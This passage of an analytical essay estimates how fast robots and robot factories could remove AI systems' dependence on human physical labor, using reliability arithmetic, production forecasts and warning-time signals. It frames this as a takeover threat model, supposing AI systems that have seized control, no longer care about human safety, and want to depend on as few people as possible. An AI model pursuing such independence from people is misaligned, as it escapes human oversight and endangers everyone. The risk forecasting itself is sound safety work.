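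Even then, the robots might need some preparation. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the Gemini models improved greatly with a few weeks of additional training and then lost little performance when they moved to the Mercedes plants. Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of training, according to Innovation Post. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that a smaller version that runs on the robot itself adapts to unfamiliar robots faster than its predecessor and ends up more reliable. If adaptation keeps getting faster, it will delay a rollout by days rather than months.

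### Reliability thresholds

Usefulness can rise much faster than skill. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds with the same probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task. Then

chance of completing the task = p⁵⁰

If a task takes about 50 steps, a robot with 99 percent reliability per step completes it 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it completes the task 95 percent of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore reduces failures from about two jobs in five to one in twenty.

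The effect on labor is even larger. If each step takes ten seconds and a person needs five minutes to rescue a robot after a failure, the number of robots one person can keep working is a robot's working time between failures divided by five minutes.

| Reliability per step | 50-step task succeeds | Work between failures | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 3 minutes | 0.7 |
| 98% | 36% | 8 minutes | 1.7 |
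| 99% | 61% | 17 minutes | 3.3 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2.8 hours | 33 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 28 hours | 333 |

At 95 percent reliability, one person cannot keep even one robot working, so the owner would be better off having that person do the job instead. A robot that works as fast as a person starts to save labor at about 96.7 percent reliability. One that takes two and a half times as long, as the earlier estimate for humanoids assumed, starts to save labor at about 98.7 percent. A better policy makes no difference to the owner until the robot starts to save labor, after which each further improvement reduces the number of people needed.

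By the same arithmetic, if the 96 percent success rate at Mercedes is per bracket, the robot would get a whole tray of 20 right on the first try only 44 percent of the time. If the rate is per tray of 20, the robot placed about 99.8 percent of individual brackets correctly, which would put it well past the break-even point.

Even with a threshold, the speed of progress depends on how quickly the error rate falls. If developers halved the error rate every year, starting from 95 percent reliability per step, the success rate on the 50-step task would rise from 8 percent to 28, 53 and then 73 percent over the next three years. That climb is steep, but anyone who measured the reliability of single steps could see it coming. If the error rate halved every three months, the same climb would take nine months.

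Two things can make the climb steeper than the formula suggests, and one is the ability to recover from errors. If a robot fails at 5 percent of steps but notices and corrects four out of five failures, its effective reliability per step is 99 percent. That would raise the success rate of the long task from 8 to 61 percent, even if the robot's first attempts were no more accurate.

The other is that steps differ in difficulty. Suppose a robot does 49 steps of a repair with 99.9 percent reliability but can plug in the last connector only one time in ten. It completes about 10 percent of repairs. If a new policy makes the connector as reliable as the rest, it completes 95 percent. Until then, the robot looks almost useless despite its progress on the other steps. This seems the most realistic way for software to make robots suddenly useful, because many real jobs contain one or two steps that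 require careful contact.

Sometimes a small change is enough to make a robot much more capable. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, described an early air-fryer experiment in which the robot's success rate rose from 5 to 95 percent after the team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task to the model, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. Exame gives the same figures but says they compare no instructions with human guidance, which makes the improvement less surprising. In both accounts, the policy could already make the necessary movements and nobody retrained it, so an overhang can exist in the software as well as in the robot bodies.

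### One operator for every machine

Copying and reliability thresholds both concern policies that developers train for robots, but a general AI system might make this training unnecessary. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job.

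A reader made the same point in a comment on the Inference Magazine essay, arguing that people become good at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so an AI that could not do this would hardly count as a product of an intelligence explosion. The shirt-folding comparison only partly supports this argument, because the ten operators who matched π0.7 on their first attempts with larger arms had already spent an average of 375 hours teleoperating robots. Still, they needed no practice on that task with those arms, whereas policies often fail when only a gripper or a camera position changes. An AI with the same flexibility would remove much of the work of adapting software to individual machines.

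*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) is the best test of this idea so far. A joint research team connected OpenAI's general AI model GPT-6 Astra to eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid. The model had not been trained on any of them and received no demonstrations. It received camera images, issued commands such as where to move the gripper, and used the results to choose its next action. It also received written information about each robot, including joint limits, camera positions and, on some platforms, advice on where to grasp. Trials were normally limited to 60 minutes, and an operator held an emergency stop.

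GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot. It failed all 11 plug-insertion trials across three platforms. Those failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24 percent, but even that would be too low for factory use.

General reasoning can help a robot work around a blocked view. In one test, a robot had to put a flower into a vase, but the flower blocked the gripper camera's view of the vase's mouth. On a robot with two arms, the model moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening, then completed the insertion. On a single-armed robot, the insertion failed. Demonstrations rarely include this use of a second arm's camera because a human operator usually watches the scene directly.

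Slowness is the main obstacle. On the humanoid, a Unitree G1, a single manipulation trial took over an hour, and the model spent about 90 percent of each run computing its next action. Even if computing took no time, picking up an object and dropping it would still take more than six minutes, so the model would need fewer and better movements as well as faster computing.

The cost is less of a problem than the time. In one set of simulated tasks, which the model nearly always completed, each attempt took almost an hour and used about a million tokens, the units of text and image data that AI companies charge for. The team puts the price of a million tokens at roughly a dollar. If a person could do the same task in a minute, using the model would cost as much as paying that person $60 an hour, which is high but not absurd. Prices for a given level of AI ability have also been falling quickly.

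A general model can also supervise a faster policy. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks that require precise work with two arms, the older policy π0.5 succeeded in about 7 percent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra alone in about 16 percent. When π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra checked and corrected them, success rose to 26 percent. Letting GPT-6 Astra study demonstrations beforehand raised their combined success rate to 54 percent but took about seven times as much computing.

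Google is developing its models in the same direction. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites two Google announcements, from October and November 2026, that offer versions of Gemini 4 for robotics, the second billed as faster. A general model that improves every few months for other reasons, such as demand for coding and office work, would also get somewhat better at controlling robots. Its developers might not notice how much better until somebody connected it to one. Past progress in robotics is a poorer guide to this kind of sudden gain than to the other two.

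### The case for gradual progress

Predictions of a sudden breakthrough have so far been premature. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that the ChatGPT moment for general robotics was "just around the corner", and in January 2026 that one for physical AI was "nearly here". OODA Loop's *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* reproduces a columnist's reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months and that robots are nowhere near that. A co-founder of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, and the former head of Everyday Robots, Google's project to build general-purpose helper robots, also expect no single breakthrough. In the Toyota Research Institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, the institute's head, Gill Pratt, accepts that robots' "brains" are improving but says reasoning and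 data still limit them.

**Data.** Language models learned from text that people had already written. No comparable record of robot movements exists, so developers have to create one. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a policy cited in *ActionCodec2* (2026), trained on one of the largest collections, with more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement. That is about 17 years of a person's waking time. If a language model trains on ten trillion words, a person would need roughly 670 million hours to read the same text.

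Nobody knows how much data robots need, so it is unclear how serious the shortage is. A thousand operators who each recorded 20 useful hours a week could produce another 100,000 hours in five weeks, so a rich company can multiply the present collections fairly quickly. Matching the language model's 670 million hours would take the same operators more than 600 years, but policies that start from models already trained on images and text should need far less data.

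The variety of robot training data may matter more than the number of hours recorded. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20 percent of their robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on new tasks fell sharply, while removing a random 20 percent did much less harm. Recording more hours of shirt folding is easy, but finding a thousand different kitchens, factories and broken machines takes time and permission from their owners.

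Touch data are even scarcer, although Brooks's complaint that nobody collects them is becoming less true. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on a Chinese dataset with 5,000 hours of manipulation, so that robots with different touch sensors could share what they learned.

Inference Magazine notes that an AI can attempt a mathematics problem on a computer at almost no cost, while every attempt by a robot takes real time and can break something. Google once ran a large group of robot arms around the clock to collect attempts, but later shut it down.

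Even if robots learned a task instantly, testing them would take time. To be 95 percent confident that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At ten seconds each, one robot can do this in a little over eight hours. To show with the same confidence that a dangerous accident happens less than once in a million steps, the team needs about three million steps without one, which would take one robot about 8,300 hours. Fifty robots could finish in a week, but they would have to start again after any change to the policy that might affect safety.

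**Simulation** lets developers avoid much of this, but success in a simulator may not carry over to real robots, as tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate. In simulation, the model could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps, and it succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on several sets of tasks. On RoboDojo, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 82 percent, because it could keep correcting its mistakes.

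This was not possible on real robots. A gripper that touched the table while folding thin cloth triggered a protective stop, which ended the trial. A finger motor stalled and heated to 62 °C during repeated attempts to grasp. Another robot's torso overheated, ending both attempts at a flower-collecting task. The simulator also pauses while the model computes, but in the real world a dropped part may roll out of reach during that time.

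Robots also have trouble telling when they have failed, which they must do before they can recover. In one simulated task, GPT-6 Astra treated a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model that directs Google DeepMind's motor policy, estimates how much of a task is complete to within the correct 20-percent range only 57 percent of the time, according to Innovation Post.

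**Rare cases.** Self-driving cars show how long the last few failures can take to fix. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. The company didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. The cars could handle an ordinary trip years before anyone could trust them with every trip, because they kept meeting situations that nobody had recorded, such as unusual roadworks or a person directing traffic by hand.

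Waymo's history is a reasonable forecast for robots that work among the public, but factory robots will probably face a shorter delay. A car that makes a rare mistake at speed can kill someone, and it cannot always stop safely. If a fixed arm behind a fence drops a bracket, it can stop and wait for help, so its owner can start using it when it is much less reliable. AI systems that no longer cared about human safety would accept an even lower standard, though broken machines would still be a loss to them.

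### Could automated researchers speed it up?

AI systems that did most of the research themselves might shorten all these delays. Inference Magazine describes how such systems could design learning methods that extract more from each demonstration and build better simulators so that robots need fewer real attempts. The systems could run thousands of these projects in parallel.

In an early version of this, Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, its general AI model, to help develop Gemini Robotics 2.5, Infobae reports. The model built a detailed digital copy of one real scene from camera footage and generated thousands of simulated trials in it. It also helped researchers use video to work out why a task had failed. People still chose what to work on and ran the robots, and Infobae does not report how much time the model saved.

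Inference Magazine's main objection is that researchers must still test whether a robot learns better on real robots, whereas they can test a new language model entirely on a computer. Suppose a cycle of improvement takes four weeks, with three spent on design, coding and analysis and one on trials with real machines. Automated researchers who did their part instantly would make the cycle only four times faster. If they also halved the trials by choosing them better, it would be eight times faster.

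With an eightfold speedup, a reliability improvement that now takes four years would take six months. But laboratories would still produce a series of better robots, and outsiders would see them unless the developers kept the results to themselves.

More robots would also shorten the trials. A company with access to ten thousand humanoids could collect 10,000 hours of attempts in an hour, across all the different places where the robots are located. The installed base therefore matters to the overhang argument even if it is too small to replace many workers, because it may be large enough to train the policy. People would need to be nearby to reset the scenes and repair the robots, at least until the policy had learned to do both.

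Better simulators would help less with the hardest contact problems. To model how a plug catches on the edge of a socket, a simulator needs accurate measurements of the friction, stiffness and wear of those parts. Automated researchers could decide which measurements matter most, but robots or people would still have to take them from real objects. Robots could therefore improve very quickly at moving boxes and sorting parts while lagging at plugging in connectors and making delicate repairs, and a maintenance job that includes one such step would still need a person.

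## How much of the labor gap would close, and how fast

If developers got past these problems and released a policy that could control most robot bodies well, robots already in place would start to replace people within days or weeks. On the earlier assumptions about hours, speed and the share of usable machines, they would do the work of about 362,500 full-time workers. Further replacement would have to wait for factories to build new robots. The overhang argument depends on the immediate gain, but a few years later almost all robot labor would come from new machines.

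### How fast factories could build robots

Denain and Rivière, whose Epoch AI study supplied several of the robot counts for 2025, also estimated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. They assume that demand would then be almost unlimited and manufacturers could raise all the money they need, with ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers running the expansion. They mostly set aside robots that build other robots, and they don't model how a superintelligent AI might speed up the expansion.

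Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. They look instead at how production changed when a war suddenly raised demand. In the table, a figure of 2 means that output doubled each year.

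| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 |

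In the cases judged most comparable, war multiplied the yearly growth figure by 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber production sped up more, but the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with huge government spending.

Denain and Rivière assume that the leap in robot ability comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months. Recent sales are consistent with this. Manufacturers shipped 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, or 64,000 a year, which would grow to about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027 at that pace. Doubling every nine months is 2.5-fold growth a year, and the wartime multipliers would raise this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would bring output to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

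We can't learn from past wars which part of a robot would run out first, so the study also examines factories and components. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take 6 to 9 months if cost were not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it would take more than two years. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months.

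Building 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The project could replace millions of workers, but it would first need this much smaller workforce.

Most components would not limit robot production. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The exception is the reducer, a set of precise gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

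Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit load-bearing joints such as thighs, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The fairly simple humanoid in the study uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. The supply of either kind would therefore limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times the 2025 output, even if humanoid makers bought every reducer. Dexterous hands would lower the limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators per hand. If most makers followed this design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

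Suppliers can expand, because making reducers requires accuracy to a few micrometres but not the clean rooms that chip factories need. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they find a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible.

They conclude that factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on schedule. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests, mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity instead of robots. The estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year, but quadrupeds need reducers too, and most have no arms.

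### A simple forecast

These rates can be combined with the existing stock of robots to estimate how long replacement would take. The forecast makes four assumptions.

1. Existing robots supply 362,500 worker-equivalents on the day the software arrives.
2. Each new humanoid adds one worker-equivalent, which is what a robot contributes if it works 100 hours a week at 0.4 times a person's speed.
3. Factories produce new humanoids at a constant rate from the first day.
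4. No robot wears out, and every robot works where AI systems need it.

The time needed is then

years = (people to replace − 362,500) ÷ humanoids built per year

The table uses three rates: the present reducer limit, a rate that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and the top of their plausible range.

| People to replace | Replaced at once | 500,000 robots a year | 2 million a year | 10 million a year |
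|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 91% | 4 weeks | 1 week | 1 to 2 days |
| 1 million | 36% | 15 months | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 10 million | 4% | 19 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 20 million | 2% | 39 years | 10 years | 2 years |

If AI systems depend on 20 million people, new software cannot end the physical-labor bottleneck abruptly, because existing robots could replace only 2 percent of them and factories would have to build the rest. If they depend on only a million, existing robots could cover more than a third of the work at once, and the rest could follow within months. How abrupt the change would be therefore depends more on the number of people to replace than on anything about the robots. Cotra's guess of tens of millions falls at the slow end of the table.

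The third assumption is too optimistic, because factories cannot start at full speed. Suppose output instead rises smoothly from 200,000 a year to 2 million or 10 million over three years and then stays there. Replacing 20 million people would take almost twelve years at the lower rate and a little over four at the higher one, both about two years longer than the table shows. Replacing a million would take 15 to 19 months, and roughly four or five months longer without the overhang of existing robots.

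The fourth assumption matters even more at low production rates. *How quickly could robots scale up*, the estimate based on converted car factories, assumes that a robot working around the clock lasts three years. At that lifespan, factories making 2 million robots a year could keep at most 6 million in service, so they would never replace 20 million people. Factories making 10 million a year could sustain 30 million. A robot that worked fewer hours would probably last longer, but production would still have to keep growing to replace 20 million people.

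### Car factories as a hidden reserve

If new production matters so much more than the existing stock, the most important idle hardware may be the factories that could make robots. *How quickly could robots scale up* uses weight to estimate how many robots converted car factories could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If each robot weighs 80 kilograms and half the capacity is lost in the conversion, those factories could make about 840 million robots a year, which the post rounds to a billion.

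Weight is a poor measure of how hard a robot is to make, as several people pointed out in the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*. A humanoid has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. A billion humanoids of the simple kind in the Epoch AI study would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, about 2,000 times current output. Their batteries might require ten times as much lithium as the world now produces.

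The five-year schedule is doubtful too. One participant compared robot production with wartime aircraft production and guessed that output could grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. The post's author replied that even wartime factories had not sustained such growth for that long. At the fastest rate in the wartime table, 4.65-fold a year, the same increase would take seven and a half years.

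Converting a much smaller share of car factories would still produce far more robots than exist today. Car factories make roughly one car a year for every ten square feet of floor, so the world's car plants cover around 900 million square feet. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about an eighth of that space.

Tesla has now tried such a conversion. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company would stop making two car models and use the factory space in Fremont, California, for its Optimus robots. The last of these cars left the line in early May, and Tesla told shareholders in October that the line had begun producing the robots, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The conversion therefore took five to six months, slightly less than Denain and Rivière expected.

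Reaching full output will take much longer. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), from a Russian technology site, reports that Tesla has most of the equipment in place but still has to sort out around 10,000 parts and production details. It also lists the robot's hands and the supply of rare-earth magnets from China as unsolved problems. Tesla has not said how many robots it has made. The first ones will collect training data before they do any productive work.

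There is good reason to doubt Tesla's target of a million humanoids a year. Musk forecast about 10,000 robots for 2025, then admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, as Digital Today reports. The world's current reducer supply could support only half the target, so Tesla would need supply capacity that does not yet exist.

But if Tesla reached it, this one factory would add as much labor as all the world's existing robots in about four months. By that measure, car factories are a much larger reserve of labor than the robots already installed. They are not a hardware overhang in the usual sense, because software alone cannot turn a car line into a robot line. People have to clear the old line, install and adjust the new one, and persuade hundreds of suppliers to expand, so AI systems would depend on them for a year or more.

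*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, part of Binder's series on his growth model, finds that converting existing buildings and machines hardly speeds up the growth of a whole automated economy. The model lets a planner dismantle existing factories, houses and shops and reuse the materials, but this brings the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. Most useful machinery is already making things people need, and most other capital is housing. This is consistent with the estimates for car plants, because the shortage in the model is mainly of power stations and raw materials, not robots. The planner also has to keep people's living standards constant, which AI systems that had taken control might not do.

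### People who work under AI direction

Methods other than robots can also reduce the number of people AI systems need. A Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describes three stages of an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth in physical production once AI can do human work.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. A worker might carry a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI following the job would give advice at each step. AI systems would also coordinate large projects and improve how whole factories run. This needs no advance in robotics, so it could begin before robots are ready. In the second stage, robots and other machines take over physical work entirely and build more of themselves. In the third, very small machines do the building, since small objects take less time to make, and the total might double in days or weeks. This stage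 depends on technology that does not exist.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

- about 2 times, from bringing average workers closer to the best ones;
- about 3 times, from bringing average companies closer to the best-run ones;
- about 2 times, from office workers who switch to manual jobs after AI takes over their own.

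Extra workers increase output but don't reduce the number of people that production requires. If AI systems' goal were to depend on fewer people rather than to produce more, only the first two gains would help. Together they would cut the number of necessary workers about sixfold, from 20 million to 3.3 million. Existing robots could replace about 11 percent of those 3.3 million immediately, and 2 million new robots a year could replace the rest in about 18 months instead of ten years.

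Sixfold is probably too high an estimate for the industries that matter most, because it comes from comparing average companies with excellent ones, and the firms that make advanced chips are already among the best-run in the world. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. But even a twofold gain would halve the number of robots needed and cost little more than phones and software.

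In her conversation with Lee, Cotra imagines a version of this that matters more for takeover, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces replace specialists by doing unskilled work under an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, at least a decade before robots could do everything people can. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would not put up with it. AI direction would therefore make individual workers easier to replace, because an AI could instruct anybody willing to do their work, but AI systems would still need people.

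### When robots build robots

Once robots can staff the factories and mines, each new robot helps build the next ones, and output grows exponentially. The simple forecast leaves out this growth because it assumes that the same number of robots is built each year.

Forethought estimates how quickly robots could double in number in two ways. One compares the value of US manufacturing's yearly output with the value of its buildings and machines. The output is worth about half as much, so the buildings and machines could reproduce themselves in roughly two years if they made nothing else. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

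The other method estimates how fast the robot population could double from the time a humanoid takes to earn back its cost. A humanoid that worked day and night, as well as the most productive workers, might do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Five months is too short a doubling time because it would also require new factories within weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year because AI would also do the design and management. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double.

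Binder reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. US government input-output tables list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. Using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann, he calculates the fastest rate at which these industries could grow together if they reinvested all their output. Today this growth is impossible because there aren't enough workers to staff the extra factories. Binder's model removes that limit by replacing every worker with robots and computers.

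The doubling time is

doubling time in years = 0.69 ÷ yearly growth rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. With these costs and factories running at today's hours, the economy would grow at a continuous rate of 0.56 per year and double in about 15 months. If factories ran their equipment as intensively as in a national emergency, the rate would be 0.79 and the economy would double in less than 11 months. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years.

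One reader of the post doubted that chip production could keep up, because the industry is very complex and has long waits for equipment. Binder replied that chips are a small part of total capital and that the industry could make up for long waits by expanding production. The reader still doubted that money could speed up such an industry enough. This objection applies especially to self-sufficient AI, which would have to make chips even if the rest of the economy could grow without them. On the other side, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that factories would also adapt their methods to cheap robot labor, and puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

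Growth this fast could not begin immediately, because today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services and has too few of the machine tools, metal works and construction equipment needed for rapid expansion. In Part 2 of the series, machinery output doubles within months, but energy output takes about four years to double the first time and about two the second. Energy is slow because power stations are expensive and the economy already uses a great deal of power. Using equipment intensively would shorten the first doubling of energy output to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would lengthen it to about four again. With intensive use and no construction delays, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which is similar to the simple forecast when output took three years to reach 10 million robots a year.

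Exponential growth also changes how much time an overhang saves. If robot labor doubled every year, 362,500 worker-equivalents would take almost six years to become 20 million. Starting with a tenth as many would add a little over three years. The installed base would therefore save more time if robots built robots than if people did, provided the existing robots could do the building. Most could not, because they are arms fixed in place in factories.

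All of Binder's figures start from the point when machines can do every kind of work. They show how quickly an independent machine economy could grow, but not how long the economy would take to become independent.

### The last few tasks

Lee expects a long timeline mainly because companies have little reason to automate the last part of a job. A robot bolted to the floor can often do 90 percent of the work more cheaply than a humanoid if a person sets a box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, keep people for the rest, and then expand the whole system. His examples are loggers, people who climb telephone poles to replace cables, and people who crawl under buildings to connect fibres.

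Binder considers a similar objection to his own forecast, that some tasks might be hard to automate. He replies that workers freed from every other task could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that by then someone will have found a way to automate the rest.

This answers an objection about growth, but Lee's objection is about dependence. Suppose 20 million people now support AI systems, and machines take over 19 tasks in 20. At today's output, the remaining tasks need a million people. If production then grows 20-fold, they need 20 million again. Growth would cancel this reduction in dependence unless the remaining tasks were automated along the way. AI systems that wanted to depend on as few people as possible would have to stay small until those tasks were automated.

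The last tasks also need more people than their share of the work suggests, because they are spread out. A remote pumping station might need only one hour of human work a week, a fortieth of a job, but somebody still has to be close enough to reach it when it fails. If the failure cannot wait, the station needs cover around the clock, which takes at least five people who each work 40 hours a week. With 20,000 such sites, that is 100,000 people, although the work itself would occupy only 500. Cotra thinks it plausible that an AI civilization with millions of robots would need only thousands of people, and Lee does not. Their disagreement depends partly on how many sites there are and how far apart they are, which nobody has measured.

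Robots that could travel would reduce this problem, and so would AI systems that accepted more breakdowns. A company keeps a person on call because an hour without power loses money. AI systems that only needed to survive could let a distant site fail and send a robot within a few days, which Cotra's weaker standard of adequacy allows. Tolerating breakdowns would be harder at a chip factory, where many machines work in sequence and one failed step can stop the others.

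It is unclear how long the last tasks would take to automate once robots could do most of the others. Lee compares them to the rare situations that delayed Waymo's driverless cars. Ten years ago, he says, the software already handled 99 percent of cases, but nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. Binder assumes AGI, which he defines as able to do the mental part of any job. With such AGI, the last tasks would mostly be hardware problems, such as the delicate work inside a chip-making machine. Better robot hands and redesigned equipment would solve them. These take years to develop, but their progress is more predictable than Waymo's was on rare cases.

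### Slow adoption

Even robots that work well can spread slowly. Lee again cites Starship's delivery robots, which he once wrote seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but most places still have none of its robots, even though the hardware needed no technical breakthrough. Based on this and similar cases, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots.

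Starship's robots are weak evidence about an overhang, because each new delivery area needs new robots, staff and permits. In an overhang, a factory would not have to wait for machines, but it would still have to trust the software. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, so many industrial customers expect 99.99 percent reliability. The humanoid maker Agility has reached this in some specific uses, but not with a robot that does many different jobs. Safety standards for humanoids are still in development, though the general rules for industrial machines already apply to them.

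Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues more broadly against sudden effects in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology. He describes four phases between an advance in AI and its effect on the economy: models improve, companies turn them into products, a few users adopt the products, and then organizations change how they work. He expects the last phase to take decades and concludes that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

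His main example is the electrification of factories. A single steam engine used to drive a whole factory through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else, and they gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had given machines their own motors, rearranged the floor around the assembly line, and changed how they hired and trained workers.

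The overhang scenario involves the same kind of simple replacement, with new software in old arms on old production lines. If electrification is a good guide, the first gains would be small, because the lines were designed for arms that cannot see or adapt. But the owners in Narayanan's example had to find a better layout by trial and error, whereas a capable AI could plan one and test it in simulation before anybody moved a machine. Narayanan also makes an exception for a break with the past caused by something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, though he doubts that even this would affect jobs immediately.

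Binder thinks the time adoption takes would delay the explosion by only a few years. He compares AI workers to skilled immigrants rather than to cars or trains, which needed roads and tracks first. Forethought adds that smartphones, solar panels and electric cars have each had periods when their numbers doubled about every two years. People could start using these popular products with little preparation. AI for robots already in place might spread in the same way if the robots needed no retrofit, but most industrial arms need one.

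Many causes of slow adoption would matter less to AI systems that had taken control. They would not need customers, permits or a profit, and they could accept a production line that stopped several times a day. They would still have to move machines, fit cameras and find out which tasks the software could not do. The more of this work people had already done for commercial reasons, the less time it would take. Slow adoption before a takeover would leave fewer robots in useful places, so AI systems would need human labor for longer afterwards.

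## Warning time and which robots to count

Factories need years to build millions of robots, and anyone can watch them do it. New software can reach a robot already in place within days. How much notice people get before AI systems can do without them therefore depends on what they watch. Warning time is the time between a signal that observers notice and the moment the physical-labor bottleneck ends. An event that nobody has heard about warns nobody, so warning time has two parts:

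warning time = time from the event to the end of the bottleneck − time until observers learn of the event

The second part is large for official statistics. Reuters reported that IFR scheduled its 2025 counts of industrial and service robots for 24 September 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. Our World in Data's *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026), which republishes IFR's figures, stops at 2024 and will not include newer data before April 2027. Suppose a company releases a much better robot policy in January 2027 and its customers' robots are doing new jobs by March. If IFR keeps to its calendar, the count that covers those robots will come out in September 2028, a year and a half after they started the new jobs.

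### Early and late signals

A warning signal is early if observers can detect it before the software works, and late if it appears only afterwards. The number of deployed autonomous robots, meaning those that do useful work without a person controlling them, is a late signal by definition. It stays low however many capable robot bodies exist, and rises only once someone has software that can run them.

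In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of deployed autonomy for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated 14 tasks on a five-step scale that runs from early research, through two laboratory stages and a pilot stage, to production. Only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks, picking up mixed items in warehouses, had reached production. Rivière and Denain also noted that most industrial robots still follow scripts or a remote operator. An official who tracked only deployed autonomy would have little reason to think about factory arms until a better control policy arrived.

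Investors tend to watch even later signals. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, from an investor's report on the field, looks at whether customers renew after a pilot, how many hours the robots work, and how often people have to step in. These signals are sensible for investors, who at worst miss some profit by waiting for them, but a government that waited for them might have no time left to respond.

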